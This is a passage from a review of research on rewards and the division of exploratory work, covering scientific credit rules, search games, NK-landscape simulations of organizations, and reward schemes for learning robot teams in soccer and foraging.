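where z is the list of all agents' actions, G(z) is the group's result, and z₋ᵢ is the same list with agent i's action removed or replaced by a fixed one. Agent i cannot influence the second term, so any change in its action changes Dᵢ and G by the same amount. The subtraction also removes much of the variation that other agents cause. When the agent's action is simply removed, Dᵢ is the marginal-contribution reward. In practice, replacing the action with an average one often made learning easier.

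According to Tumer and Agogino, this method had already improved the routing of data packets by a factor of three over a standard shortest-path algorithm. In their own experiment, learning agents moved around a grid and collected tokens of different values. Agents with difference rewards did significantly better than those with a shared reward or purely selfish rewards.

The main practical difficulty is working out the second term, which is what the group would have achieved without the agent. This is easy when agents search boxes for a single prize. Nakajima's "sole-rescue" rule pays the prize if exactly one searcher opened the right box, and pays nobody if two or more did. Suppose there are at least as many boxes as searchers and each box has some chance of holding the prize. Then in every equilibrium where nobody randomizes, the searchers open the most promising boxes, one each, because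 a searcher that shares a box earns nothing there and would gain by moving to any empty one. But the searchers still need a signal to settle on one of these equilibria, and two who open the same box have a reason to hide that they both did and split the prize privately.

### Credit for scientific discoveries

Philosophers of science arrived at the equal-split game by asking why scientists do not all pursue the most promising idea. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists who could use either of two methods to determine a molecule's structure. Everyone agrees that method I is more likely to work. Chemists who choose the method most likely to give them the truth all use method I, so they never find the answer if only method II works. Chemists who want to win a prize also consider how many others are using each method. If all users of the successful method are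 equally likely to win, a chemist's chance of winning is the method's probability of success divided by the number of chemists using it.

Kitcher assumed that n people using method i succeed with probability pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn)). This probability approaches pᵢ as more people use the method, and k determines how quickly. To keep the algebra simple, he also assumed that at most one method can work. If k is large enough, about p₁N/(p₁ + p₂) of N prize-seekers end up using method I. With nine chemists, p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.3 and k = 1, six use method I and three use method II, and the group's chance of success is 88.4 percent. The best split, five and four, gives 89.0 percent. Nine truth-seekers, all using method I, have a 60 percent chance.

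The result is less favorable if a method needs a critical mass of people. In Kitcher's second formula, a method's chance of success rises slowly as the first people join, then faster, and stops rising beyond a certain number. Suppose there are 100 chemists, 20 are enough to reach a method's full potential, and p₁ and p₂ are again 0.6 and 0.3. If all 100 use method I, each has a 0.6 percent chance of the prize. A chemist who switched to method II alone would have about a 0.2 percent chance, so nobody switches. Kitcher's remedy was for laboratory directors to move whole teams. If ten chemists switched together, each would have a 1.5 percent chance.

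Kitcher did not consider marginal-contribution rewards, but by his formula they would also solve this problem. The hundredth person on method I adds nothing, because 20 are enough, while the first person on method II adds 0.2 percentage points to the group's chance. Each further person on method II also adds something, until 20 have moved and the group's chance is 90 percent.

Scientists rarely split credit equally. Under the priority rule, whoever makes a discovery first gets the credit, even if others were close. Strevens (2003) argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* that this rule allocates effort efficiently when a second success adds little to the first, which he thinks is typical of science. If all scientists on a project are equally likely to be first, each expects the same credit as under an equal split, so the two-box calculation also applies to the priority rule.

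In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) objected that scientists in these models know too much. They simulated 500 scientists who chose between two equally valuable projects, the harder of which needed more people to succeed. Each scientist's reward was their marginal contribution to their project's chance of success. When all scientists could see what everyone else was doing, most worked on the harder project, which was best for the group. When they could see only half as far, most chose the easier one. When they could see less than about 30 percent as far, nobody worked on the harder project.

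This happened because the scientists counted only the colleagues they could see, so they underestimated how many others were already on the easier project and overestimated what they would add to it. Scientists could estimate the total from those they see, but Muldoon and Weisberg doubt this would work, because neighbors tend to study similar problems and nobody knows the size of the field. They also argue that the priority rule would make the crowding worse than marginal-contribution rewards do. Their objection is weaker when all agents can see a complete record of who is doing what.

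Disagreement about how hard the projects were was less harmful. Muldoon and Weisberg gave the projects true "easiness" values of 0.02 and 0.03, and let the scientists' estimates vary around them with a standard deviation of 0.01. Only 2.5 percent of the scientists then chose the wrong project. Kitcher had already defended the assumption that scientists know such probabilities, arguing that it idealizes their rough sense that too many or too few people are using a method.

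Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, questions whether a second success adds so little. Strevens's argument assumes that published findings can be replicated, but studies of scientific research cast doubt on this. If the first finder may be mistaken, the group benefits when somebody checks, but the priority rule gives little or no reward for checking. The sole-rescue rule has the same weakness, because it gives no prize when two searchers succeed.

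The economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin argued in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) that competing firms choose projects that are too similar. Suppose two firms each have a project with a 50 percent chance of success, and they split a prize of 1 if both succeed. If the projects are so alike that they always succeed or fail together, each firm expects 0.25. If one firm switches to an unrelated project with the same chance, at least one of them succeeds 75 percent of the time, and each expects 0.375. The switch raises the pair's expected winnings by 0.25 but those of the firm that switches by only 0.125, because its rival can now win alone too. A firm would refuse to switch if the unrelated project cost 0.2 more, even though the pair would gain. This calculation, too, leaves out any value from a second success that confirms or improves on the first.

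According to Kleinberg and Oren (2011), in *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*, competition can produce a better division of work when credit is not split equally. They studied two common complaints about science, that some questions earn more credit than they deserve and that some researchers do. Either kind of unfairness can lead self-interested researchers to the best division of work.

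Both work in the example where the two boxes hold the prize with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. If a prize found in the second box is worth 1.2 instead of 1, a searcher expects 0.36 from moving there and 0.35 from sharing the first box, so the searchers separate. This works for any value between about 1.17 and 4.67. Above that, both would open the second box. Alternatively, one searcher could receive all the credit whenever both find the prize. The other then expects nothing from the first box and opens the second. Kleinberg and Oren proved that, for equally able researchers, a steep enough ranking of this kind makes every equilibrium optimal. The ranking also gives identical searchers the signal they otherwise lack for choosing different boxes.

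Paying extra for the right questions, however, requires knowing which ones researchers are neglecting. A ranking doesn't require this knowledge, but researchers near the bottom get almost nothing when their work overlaps with others', and they may leave the field.

Fear of losing a race can have a similar effect. In a student project, *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects*, Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018) added a penalty for being scooped to Kleinberg and Oren's model. They proved that the penalty lowers the worst-case ratio from 2 to below 1.5 for identical researchers who do not randomize. In the two-box example, suppose that when both researchers find the prize, one of them, chosen at random, gets all of it and the other suffers a loss. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a loss of more than a seventh of the prize is enough to make them choose different boxes.

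### Competing by taking risks

Competition for credit also affects how much risk researchers take. *How competition propels scientific risk-taking* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2025) presents a model in which each researcher chooses a project's probability of success. Riskier projects produce more valuable results when they succeed, and a fixed number of prizes goes to the most valuable results. If everyone chose the same level of risk, one researcher could choose a slightly riskier project and, if it succeeded, have the most valuable result.

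In small groups, researchers randomize over a range of risks, because a safe project can still win if enough risky ones fail. In large groups, the number of failures is predictable and safe projects no longer win. All researchers then choose nearly the same probability of success, equal to the number of prizes divided by the number of researchers. With one prize for every four researchers, everyone chooses projects that succeed about a quarter of the time, so competition makes them all explore without dividing the work among them.

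Researchers can divide between risky and safe projects if they don't have to compete. Gross and Bergstrom considered a large field in which any successful study can appear in an ordinary journal for a reward of 1, and an elite journal can publish a quarter of the field. If the elite journal's reward is 2, half of the researchers choose projects with a 50 percent chance of success and the other half choose completely safe ones. If the reward is 3, three quarters choose risky projects, with a one-in-three chance of success. At 4 or more, nobody chooses a safe project.

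As long as some researchers play safe, everyone expects a payoff of exactly 1, so more entry and more risk cancel the whole benefit of the higher reward. The equilibrium does not require lasting roles, because each researcher could decide at random whether to take a risk. The model does not show which mixture of safe and risky work would be best for science, because it does not measure the group's result.

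### When searchers share their clues

In the two-box example, both searchers know the same probabilities. Nakajima examined what happens when searchers have separate pieces of evidence that they can pool. A prize is equally likely to be in any of 16 boxes, and each of eight searchers can open one box. Each searcher receives a private clue that names the right box with probability 0.2 and otherwise names one of the other boxes at random.

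| How the searchers choose | Average number of different boxes opened | Group's success |
|---|---|---|
| All open the box that most clues name | 1.0 | 38.3% |
| They see all clues, split the prize and randomize | 2.7 | 59.9% |
| Each follows its own private clue | 6.2 | 83.2% |
| A planner sees all clues and assigns the eight best boxes | 8.0 | 85.9% |

Pooling the clues raises the chance that a single recommendation is right from 20 to 38 percent. But if everyone follows that recommendation, the group does worse than eight searchers who ignore the clues and succeed half the time by opening eight different boxes. If even one searcher drops its own clue for the majority's choice, the group's chance of success falls by 4.1 percentage points. The switch adds no new box to the search, because at least one other searcher already has a clue naming the majority's choice.

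The equal-split reward prevents complete convergence but still leaves too much crowding. Each additional clue pointing to a box multiplies its odds by 3.75, so searchers who see all the clues concentrate on the few boxes that several clues point to. They mostly neglect boxes with only one clue, although the prize is often in one of them.

Under the same equal split, self-interested searchers in this example all do better if the clues stay private. If the other seven searchers follow their own clues, a searcher expects 0.104 from the box its clue names and 0.028 from any other. Following one's own clue is therefore an equilibrium, and the group succeeds 83 percent of the time. When the clues are public and the searchers have no signal for choosing different boxes, each expects only 0.075.

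That advantage depends on the clues being independent. Nakajima also let each searcher copy a common clue with some probability and otherwise receive its own. Once the probability of copying exceeds about 0.79, searchers who know all the clues and split the prize do better than searchers who each follow their own clue. If everyone copies, following one's own clue succeeds 20 percent of the time, while splitting the prize still spreads searchers out enough to succeed 38 percent of the time.

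These calculations are exact for a simple problem with one prize and one round. The 59.9 percent figure also assumes that identical searchers randomize in the same way. If searchers who see all the clues and split the prize were numbered or had an agreed order, they could spread out further.

### Paying only correct minorities

*Optimal incentives for collective intelligence* (Mann and Helbing, 2016) studies a group that makes a prediction instead of looking for one target. The outcome is yes or no and depends on many independent factors, some more important than others. Each agent observes only one factor and votes accordingly, and the majority vote is the group's prediction. Agents gradually copy those who earn more by switching to their factors, but they still spread out if crowding lowers the reward enough.

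Mann and Helbing compared three reward rules. A fixed reward pays every correct agent the same amount. A market reward divides a fixed total equally among the correct agents. A minority reward pays correct agents only if fewer than half of the group are correct.

With 10,000 factors, the fixed reward led almost all agents to watch the single most important one. Under the market reward, agents spread out in proportion to the factors' predictive value, but only over the most important 10 percent. The group was right about 65 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent when agents were distributed evenly over all factors. Under the minority reward, agents spread out over all factors in proportion to their importance, and accuracy was close to 100 percent.

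A case with three equally important factors, where the outcome is whatever at least two of them indicate, shows how the minority reward works. If all agents watch factor 1, the group is right 75 percent of the time. An agent that watches factor 2 is also right 75 percent of the time, so no agent gains by switching under a fixed reward. But factor 2 is right when factor 1 is wrong 25 percent of the time. Under the minority reward, a lone agent watching factor 2 earns a reward in exactly those cases and the others never earn one, so agents start switching to factors 2 and 3. Once they are evenly distributed among the three factors, the majority is always right.

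At that point nobody earns anything, because no correct agent is ever in the minority. The same is true with many factors when attention matches their importance. Mann and Helbing rescaled the rewards in their simulations so that the average agent always received the same amount. A real organization would have to offer larger prizes as the rewarded events became rarer, or also pay its agents in some other way. The results also require that the truth eventually becomes known and that there are many more agents than factors. Agents who watch minor factors help here because all votes count toward one prediction. When agents search boxes for a single prize, a searcher at an unlikely box helps only if the prize is there.

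### Protecting a first discovery

Many discoveries are valuable partly because they make further discoveries easier. Patents limit free riding on the first find by giving its finder an exclusive right to what follows. In *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants*, Lampert, Meir and Teodorescu (2025) tested such a rule with groups of four people searching a map of hexagons for treasure.

About 5 percent of the hexagons contained treasure, always in clusters of three. The first treasure found in a cluster paid 320 points, and the other two paid 80 each. In every round, each player learned what a search would cost, between 5 and 35 points, and decided whether to search. Players could see where others had found treasure but not where they had failed. In half of the groups, the player who found the first treasure in a cluster had the exclusive right to search around it. In the other half, anyone could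 search there.

In theory, protection should make players search more for new clusters, since the first finder can count on the other two treasures. Players who know all the probabilities should look for a new cluster whenever the cost is below about 21 points with protection and about 17.6 without it. In the experiment, players searched for new clusters in 60 percent of rounds with protection and 53 percent without, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lampert and colleagues think that players responded more to how often a search brought a reward than to how large the reward was. In a single-player version, lowering the first reward from 320 to 260 also had no significant effect on searching.

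Protection reduced searches around treasures that someone had already found, from 90 to 78 percent of the relevant rounds, but its main benefit was that players interfered with each other less. Groups needed about 7 searches per treasure with protection and 8.4 without it, because unprotected players often searched for the same few treasures. Protection led everyone else to look elsewhere, much like the signal that separates two searchers in front of two boxes.

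Protecting an area also kept out players who could have searched it more cheaply in a given round. Lampert and colleagues suggest that group members could get some of the same coordination without excluding anyone by telling each other where they had searched and found nothing.

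## Simulations of organizations searching rugged landscapes

Agents in the game-theoretic models decide whether to explore by comparing the rewards they expect from each choice. Researchers who simulate organizations usually fix the rule by which agents copy and search instead, then observe how good and how varied the group's solutions become. Most of these researchers use NK landscapes, on which small improvements can lead to a local peak. They have learned a good deal about how copying removes variety, but only a few of their simulations vary agents' rewards.

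### Learning from an organization's code

March's 1991 paper on exploration contains an early and influential simulation of this kind, though without a landscape. The members of an organization hold beliefs about a fixed list of yes-or-no facts. The organization has a code, its official view of the same facts, as found in its training and procedures. In every round, a member who disagrees with the code about a fact switches to the code's view with a fixed probability. The organization also revises its code toward the majority view of the members who are right about more facts than the code is. Learning stops when all members agree with the code, whether or not it is right.

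March found that an organization's code ends up more accurate if members learn from it slowly. Suppose the code is wrong about one fact and three members are right about it. If each member switches to the code's view with probability 0.9 per round, the chance that any of the three is still right after two rounds is 3 percent. If the probability is 0.1, the chance is 99 percent. The organization can correct its code only while some members disagree with it, so slow learning gives it more time to do so.

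An organization with both fast and slow learners also did better than one in which everyone learned at the same intermediate rate. Some turnover helped when members learned fast. New recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but what they knew was less likely to be in the organization's code already.

Members in this simulation receive no pay. If they earned money for the accuracy of their beliefs, most would probably do best to learn fast, because the code soon becomes more accurate than the average member. The organization would then lose the disagreement that improves its code. But March set the learning rates, so the simulation does not test whether members would choose to learn fast.

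### Copying a better neighbor

David Lazer and Allan Friedman moved the problem to NK landscapes in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). They asked how a group's performance depends on who can see whom. Their agents follow the same steps in every round:

1. Each agent looks at the solutions and payoffs of its neighbors, meaning the agents it has a link to.
2. If the best neighbor has a higher payoff, the agent copies that neighbor's whole solution.
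3. Otherwise, the agent changes one element of its own solution at random and keeps the change if its payoff rises.

Groups in which everyone could see everyone else improved fastest at first, but groups in which agents saw only a few others found better solutions in the long run.

Suppose 100 agents start with different solutions to a problem with 15 yes-or-no choices. If everyone can see everyone else, all agents copy the best starting solution in the first round. They then search from the same place, so together they can test at most 15 different changes, however many agents there are. The group behaves almost like a single agent that can test all 15 changes at once, and it stops at the first local peak it reaches.

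Suppose the same agents form a ring, and each sees only the agent on either side. A good solution reaches at most two more agents per round and needs 50 rounds to reach everyone. In the meantime, distant agents keep improving their own solutions. If one of them finds a better solution, it spreads and replaces the first. The group earns less early on because most agents go many rounds without the best known solution. Which network is better therefore depends on how long the search lasts.

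### When imitation does worse than independent search

Lazer and Friedman's agents copy whole solutions. Fontanari (2015), in *Exploring NK Fitness Landscapes Using Imitative Learning*, studied a more gradual form of copying. Each agent holds a string of 12 bits. In every step, it either changes one bit at random or, with probability p, changes one bit to match the string that currently has the highest payoff in the group. The search ends when any agent reaches the highest peak. Fontanari measured the group's effort as the total number of steps that all agents took.

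Agents that never imitate need about 4,600 steps in total on any landscape, because they ignore payoffs. This total hardly changes with the number of agents until there are thousands of them, so ten agents take about a tenth of the time that one does. On a smooth landscape, five agents that imitate whenever they can need only about 90 steps. With more agents, the total rises again, because they gather around the best string and test the same changes.

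Fontanari then used a landscape with four local peaks. Intermediate-sized groups that imitated in more than 80 percent of steps often became trapped near one of these peaks and then needed far more steps than independent agents. Groups of more than 100 agents were less affected, since at least one agent was likely to start close to the highest peak and draw the others there. Every level of imitation had a best group size, at which groups did much better than independent agents.

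The cost measure makes being trapped look worse than it would be for agents that earn the payoff of their solutions. One local peak had 98 percent of the highest payoff, so a group there would earn only 2 percent less than the maximum, but Fontanari's search continues until an agent finds the highest peak.

The later paper *When more of the same is better* (Fontanari, 2016) bears more directly on the division of exploratory labor because it includes groups whose agents differ in their fixed tendency to imitate, so some mostly explore and others mostly copy. On rugged landscapes with 12 bits, groups of between 20 and 2,000 identical agents were easily trapped. Groups with varied tendencies mostly avoided this and did slightly better than independent agents. At group sizes where imitation was harmful, agents that rarely imitated were the most likely to find the highest peak.

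However, small groups of identical agents got the best results overall. They were too small to crowd heavily around one string, and they spread good partial solutions quickly. On a larger, 18-bit landscape, varied groups did best below about ten agents, and identical ones did clearly better between 10 and 30. So a lasting mixture of explorers and copiers can protect a group that is too large for its problem, but choosing a better group size can make the mixture unnecessary. Fontanari assigned these tendencies at random, and agents could not change them in response to their payoffs.

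### Why experiments with people disagree

In an efficient network, any two agents are only a few links apart, so information spreads quickly. Lazer and Friedman's simulation implies that efficient networks should do worse on hard problems, given enough time. In *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested this with people. Groups of 16 searched online for good solutions to a complex problem, and each participant could see the results of a few others. Mason and Watts compared eight networks and found that groups in efficient networks did better, even though the problem had features that should have favored inefficient ones.

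Barkoczi and Galesic offered an explanation based on simulations in which agents looked at a small sample of their contacts and considered copying one of the solutions they saw. Agents using the best-member rule considered the solution with the highest payoff, while those using the conformity rule considered the most common one. In both cases, they copied the solution only if it was better than their own, and otherwise tried changing one element of their current solution.

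On landscapes with several peaks, inefficient networks did better under the best-member rule, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, while efficient networks did better under the conformity rule, as in Mason and Watts's experiment. The best-member rule spreads a good solution so fast that the group benefits from a network that slows the spread. The conformity rule spreads a solution slowly when only one agent has found it, so agents spend more time searching for themselves. An efficient network then helps the better solutions reach everyone.

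Conformity with a sample of three contacts gave the best long-run results on rugged landscapes. It did better than agents who only searched alone, so more exploration does not fully explain its success, and the group also needed a way to pass on what its members had found. Larger samples made both rules worse because they gave agents more reliable information about what others were doing, which led them to explore less.

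The difference between the two problems does not seem to explain the disagreement, since Barkoczi and Galesic found the same pattern on the landscape that Mason and Watts had used. But Barkoczi and Galesic did not know which rules Mason and Watts's participants had followed, so they inferred from the published results that the participants behaved more like conformists than like agents who copy the best performer.

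Other experimental evidence supports Lazer and Friedman. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (2020) reports a data science competition in which groups worked in either efficient or inefficient networks. In every trial, groups in inefficient networks found better solutions, and their members' average solution was also better. If Barkoczi and Galesic are right, these participants must have been more inclined to copy the best solution they saw. None of these studies compared individual with shared rewards, so they cannot show whether that difference affects which copying rule people use.

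### Imitation among firms

Two recent simulations examine how imitation affects a whole industry. In *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026), 100 firms each make 48 yes-or-no decisions on the same NK landscape. A firm first tries to improve by changing one decision at a time and imitates only when no single change helps. The simulation lasts 400 rounds.

Almirall and Tucci compared several ways of imitating. A firm could copy part of the most successful configuration among ten neighbors, or it could choose from a shared catalogue of practices, which are groups of decisions that several leading firms have in common. When using the catalogue, the firm could compare up to ten practices by working out how each would perform alongside its other decisions.

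Copying the best neighbor reduced diversity (the share of firms with distinct configurations) by 0.140 over the second half of the simulation, compared with 0.060 when firms chose from the catalogue. This comparison does not isolate the effect of using a shared source, because catalogue users also evaluated practices before adopting them. When Almirall and Tucci instead made all firms adopt the most widely shared practice, performance fell.

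Lost variety limited what firms could find later. Almirall and Tucci measured this by the best configuration that any firm discovered. Starting with nearly identical firms worsened that configuration about thirteen times as much as building the catalogue from randomly chosen firms instead of the best ones. A firm gains from comparing practices only if they would affect it differently, and similar firms produce few such alternatives.

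In some of the simulations, the landscape also changed halfway through. On average, this improved the best configuration found in industries with little diversity and worsened it in diverse ones. Similar firms had mostly run out of improvements, and the change created new ones. Diverse firms had a useful catalogue, which lost much of its value. But diverse industries still ended up with better configurations than uniform ones, even when only the diverse industries had experienced the change, so disruption only partly offset the disadvantage of uniformity.

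Their companion paper, *From Individual to Social Imitation* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026), examines evaluation more closely. Firms that adopted practices from a catalogue without checking whether they fit never did better than firms that copied a single peer. Evaluating the practices first improved results when decisions were strongly interdependent, but evaluating parts of one peer's configuration gave almost the same immediate benefit. The catalogue became more useful as problems grew. Evaluating what individual peers did was the best method in 31 percent of landscapes for the smallest problems, but in only 6 to 8 percent for the three larger sizes.

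Evaluation benefited only the firms that did it. A firm that cares only about its own results therefore has a reason to evaluate before it copies. It has less reason to preserve the industry's variety, because it keeps the gain from copying while all firms share the loss of variety. The firms in these simulations cannot weigh that gain against the loss, since they follow fixed rules for when and how to imitate.

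### What a fixed copying rule leaves out

In all of the simulations so far, agents copy because the researcher's rule requires it. An agent with individual rewards would not always follow such a rule, as the three-bit landscape from the first section shows. Suppose an agent at 110 earns 0.4 per round and sees another agent at 000 earning 0.6. Under Lazer and Friedman's rule, it copies 000 and gets stuck there. If it instead keeps testing one-bit changes at random, it has a one-in-three chance in each round of finding 111, where it would earn 0.9.

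In a single round, copying yields slightly more than searching, 0.60 compared with an average of 0.57. Over two or more rounds, searching yields more on average, so an agent that knew this landscape would not copy, even if it cared only about its own reward. Agents usually don't know the landscape, so copying a proven solution may be sensible. But the rule describes short-sighted agents, who would follow it in the same way under a shared reward. Simulations with such a rule therefore show how copying affects a group, but not that individual rewards cause the copying.

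### Paying specialists for their own part or for the group's

A few simulations do vary pay, and several of them come from researchers at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria. In *Interactions between the individual and the group level in organizations* (Blanco-Fernandez, Leitner and Rausch, 2022), an organization of 30 agents makes 12 yes-or-no decisions, divided into three subtasks of four. At the start, the program randomly assigns each subtask ten specialists, who can never work on another one.

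Three agents work at a time, one from each specialty. Agents bid for these places according to the pay they expect, and the highest bidder in each specialty wins. Each agent initially knows only one of the 16 possible solutions to its subtask. In every round, it has a fixed chance of discovering another that differs by one decision from a solution it knows, and the same chance of forgetting one that is not its best. Blanco-Fernandez and colleagues compared chances of 0, 25 and 50 percent. They also compared forming the group only once, every ten rounds and every round.

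An agent's pay is a weighted average of the score on its own subtask and the average score on the other two. Individualist pay puts 75 percent of the weight on the agent's own subtask, balanced pay 50 percent and collectivist pay 25 percent. An exact shared reward would put a third of the weight on the agent's own subtask, because each subtask contributes a third of the group's result. Collectivist pay is therefore close to a shared reward. Individualist pay is mostly an individual reward, but a quarter of it depends on the other two subtasks.

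The weights matter when subtasks affect each other. Suppose an agent can raise the score on its own subtask by 0.04, but this would lower the average score on the others by 0.03 and the group's result by about 0.007. The agent makes the change under individualist rewards, because it expects to gain 0.0225, but not under collectivist rewards, because it expects to lose 0.0125.

If the subtasks are independent, an agent cannot affect the other scores, so it prefers the same solutions under every pay scheme. In this case, groups whose members could learn came within 0.1 percent of the best possible result under all three schemes. The table shows the results for interdependent subtasks after 200 rounds, as a percentage of the best possible result.

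| Group forms | Chance of discovering a solution | Individualist pay | Balanced pay | Collectivist pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 25% | 91.8 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| Once | 50% | 91.6 | 93.4 | 94.3 |
| Every ten rounds | 25% | 92.3 | 94.1 | 94.4 |
| Every ten rounds | 50% | 91.7 | 93.4 | 93.6 |
| Every round | 25% | 89.3 | 89.3 | 87.0 |
| Every round | 50% | 88.1 | 87.1 | 84.7 |

Blanco-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that collectivist pay is associated with better performance on interdependent tasks. Their figures support this for groups that stay together for at least ten rounds, where collectivist pay raises performance by about two to three percentage points. But when the group forms anew in every round, collectivist pay does 2.3 to 3.4 points worse than individualist pay. Without learning, the pay schemes differ by less than one point.

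They do not explain the reversal. One possible reason is that agents choose solutions, and specialists bid, assuming that the other subtasks will stay as they were in the previous round. This assumption is often wrong when all three members can be replaced every round, and collectivist pay makes agents rely on it more. If so, paying for the group's result helps only when agents can roughly predict what the rest of the group will do.

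The simulation provides little evidence about whether pay sustains a division of exploratory labor. Agents discover new solutions at the same rate whatever their pay, so they cannot leave the exploring to others. They also do not copy each other, and their specialties are permanent. Pay affects only which of their known solutions agents use and which agents win a place in the group. Blanco-Fernandez and colleagues measured performance but not how much the agents' solutions differed.

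### Departments that divide the work themselves

In *On the Role of Incentives in Evolutionary Approaches to Organizational Design* (Leitner, 2021), agents have more influence over who does what. Five departments share 15 decisions, which the program initially distributes at random. Departments change one decision at a time if the change raises their pay. Every 25 rounds they can trade decisions in an auction, but no department can hold more than five.

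Leitner compared two ways for departments to trade decisions. Short-sighted departments try to give up decisions that contribute little to performance and acquire ones that contribute a lot. Long-sighted departments try to bring together decisions that affect each other. A department's own decisions account for all of its pay under the individualist scheme, half under the balanced scheme, and a quarter under the altruistic scheme. Since each department starts with a fifth of the decisions, the altruistic scheme is close to a shared reward.

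Short-sighted trading can raise a department's pay without helping the organization. A department whose decisions contribute 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 has an average of 0.63. Giving up the worst one raises its average to 0.85, but that decision still contributes 0.2 to the organization under another department. With strongly interdependent decisions and individualist pay, short-sighted departments ended up performing significantly worse than long-sighted ones. Both did worse than departments with a fixed allocation that kept as many related decisions together as possible.

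Under balanced pay, both ways of trading eventually did as well as the fixed allocation. Under altruistic pay, short-sighted trading did better than the fixed allocation in the long run. Leitner does not test why. Each trade may change which results a department cares about most, and so restart the organization's search after it has reached a local peak.

In a follow-up, *Collaborative search and autonomous task allocation in organizations of learning agents* (Leitner, 2022), neighboring departments sometimes chose their changes jointly. More complex tasks again lowered performance. When departments could trade decisions, individualist pay made this loss larger, while altruistic pay left it unchanged or slightly smaller. The departments' own allocations sometimes performed as well as a planned one, or better, without keeping related decisions together, so good performance is not evidence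 that departments have found the division of work a planner would choose.

These departments divide decisions among themselves, but they all search by the same rule. No department takes more risks in exploring than the others, and none can benefit by letting another test a solution first.

### Pay combined with social norms

Two other Klagenfurt simulations combine different pay schemes with pressure to conform. In *Interactions between social norms and incentive mechanisms in organizations* (Khodzhimatov, Leitner and Wall, 2021), agents infer which behavior is acceptable by observing each other's actions, and they care about behaving acceptably as well as about their pay. The resulting norms reduced the organization's performance, but the right pay scheme could make up for some of the loss. Individual pay was more suitable for simpler tasks and team pay for more complex ones.

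*On the effect of social norms on performance in teams* (Khodzhimatov, Leitner and Wall, 2021) adds that norms do not lower performance if the agents' tasks are highly correlated, so that what works for one agent tends to work for another. Norms lowered performance more when agents shared information about more of their tasks, but not when they communicated with more peers. Team pay still improved performance on highly complex tasks.

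These simulations include both copying and different pay schemes, which is unusual in this literature. But their agents conform because the researchers gave them a preference for conforming, under both team pay and individual pay. To find out whether individual pay itself makes agents copy more, researchers would have to let agents learn from their earnings how much to copy.

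## Learning agents paid individually, compared with agents paid as a team

Most agents in the previous section copied others because a fixed rule required it. The agents in this section learn what to do from their rewards, so individual and shared rewards can lead them to behave differently. Four experiments each tested the same task under both kinds of reward, and they provide the most direct evidence on how individual rewards affect the division of exploratory work. Their results conflict, partly because the experiments differ in how hard it is to learn from a shared reward, whether agents can develop separate policies, what exploring involves giving up, and whether the task needs different roles.

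### Soccer and foraging robots

The roboticist Tucker Balch compared reward rules in two simulated tasks in the late 1990s. In both, the robots were mechanically identical and had the same preprogrammed skills, such as moving to the ball. Each robot used Q-learning to learn separately which skill to use in which situation. In Q-learning, a robot keeps a table of the estimated long-run reward for each action in each situation. It updates these estimates as it receives rewards and comes to choose the action with the highest estimate.

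Balch (1997), in *Learning Roles*, had teams of four learning robots play soccer against a fixed team of three forwards and a goalie. A robot distinguished only two situations, being behind the ball or not. In each, it could move to the ball, get behind the ball, or drop back toward its own goal. This allows nine policies per robot and 6,561 different teams. Balch compared two rewards:

- **Shared:** every robot receives +1 when its team scores and −1 when the opponents score.
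- **Individual:** only the robot closest to the ball at that moment receives the +1 or −1.

Ten teams trained under each rule for 100 games, each ending when the two sides had scored ten goals in total. With individual rewards, all ten teams ended up with four identical forwards, an entropy of 0, and an average score of 4 to 6. With shared rewards, every team ended up with one forward, one or two goalies, and one or two robots that always tried to get behind the ball. These teams had an entropy of 1.5 bits, out of a possible 2, and won by 6 to 4 on average.

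The roles developed during learning, since all robots started with tables full of zeros. They are very unlikely to be accidental. If robots had picked policies at random, only about one team in 270 would have had such a lineup, yet all ten teams with shared rewards did. In some teams, however, one robot was still switching between goalie and the third role after 100 games.

Balch suggests that robots with individual rewards had no incentive to defend. A goalie is often closest to the ball when the opponents score but hardly ever when its own team does, so it gets penalties and almost no rewards. This problem is specific to that way of rewarding individuals. A marginal-contribution reward is also individual, but it would credit a goalie with the goals it prevents.

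The foraging task gave the opposite result for performance. In *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging*, Balch had teams of one to eight robots search a field for red and blue objects and deliver them to the bin of the same color. With individual rewards, a robot received a positive reward when it delivered an object and a negative one at all other steps. With shared rewards, all robots received the positive reward when any of them made a delivery. A third rule, shaped reward, also rewarded each robot individually for intermediate actions, such as picking up an object and carrying it toward a bin.

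Teams with individual rewards and teams with shaped rewards performed equally well, and both matched the best team that Balch had programmed by hand, in which all robots followed the same policy. Teams with shared rewards collected fewer objects, although they were the most diverse at every team size. *Hierarchic Social Entropy* (Balch, 2000) reports a rank correlation of −0.96 between diversity and performance in this task.

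Balch's tentative explanation is that soccer requires a team, while a robot can forage alone. A test with real robots supports this. After training with individual rewards, one robot collected an average of 8.4 of 20 objects in ten minutes, and two robots together collected 14.6. Each robot therefore worked almost as well next to another as it did alone, so taking different roles could help only a little.

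### Was the foragers' diversity useful?

Unlike the soccer players, the foraging robots started with random numbers in their tables. Balch notes that this made the teams as diverse as possible before they had learned anything. The diversity at the end of training may therefore have remained from the start.

The way Balch measured diversity rules out part of this explanation. For each pair of robots, Balch calculated the share of situations in which they would act differently, weighted by how often the robots had met each situation. Leftover random entries for situations that never occur thus have no effect. The next step was the calculation described in the first section, which adds up the entropy H for finer and coarser groupings. Here, the threshold h sets how different two robots can be and still belong to the same group:

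S = ∫ H(h) dh.

If two robots act differently in situations that make up 30 percent of their experience, H is 1 bit for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above it, so S is 0.3. A robot's random responses to situations it meets still count until it learns better responses.

Several findings suggest that much of the diversity did not reflect useful roles. The most diverse teams performed worst. Shaped rewards, which guide robots most closely, produced the least diversity in all but one team size, but did not improve performance over individual rewards. Balch also points out that robots rewarded for their own actions are more likely to learn the same response to the same situation.

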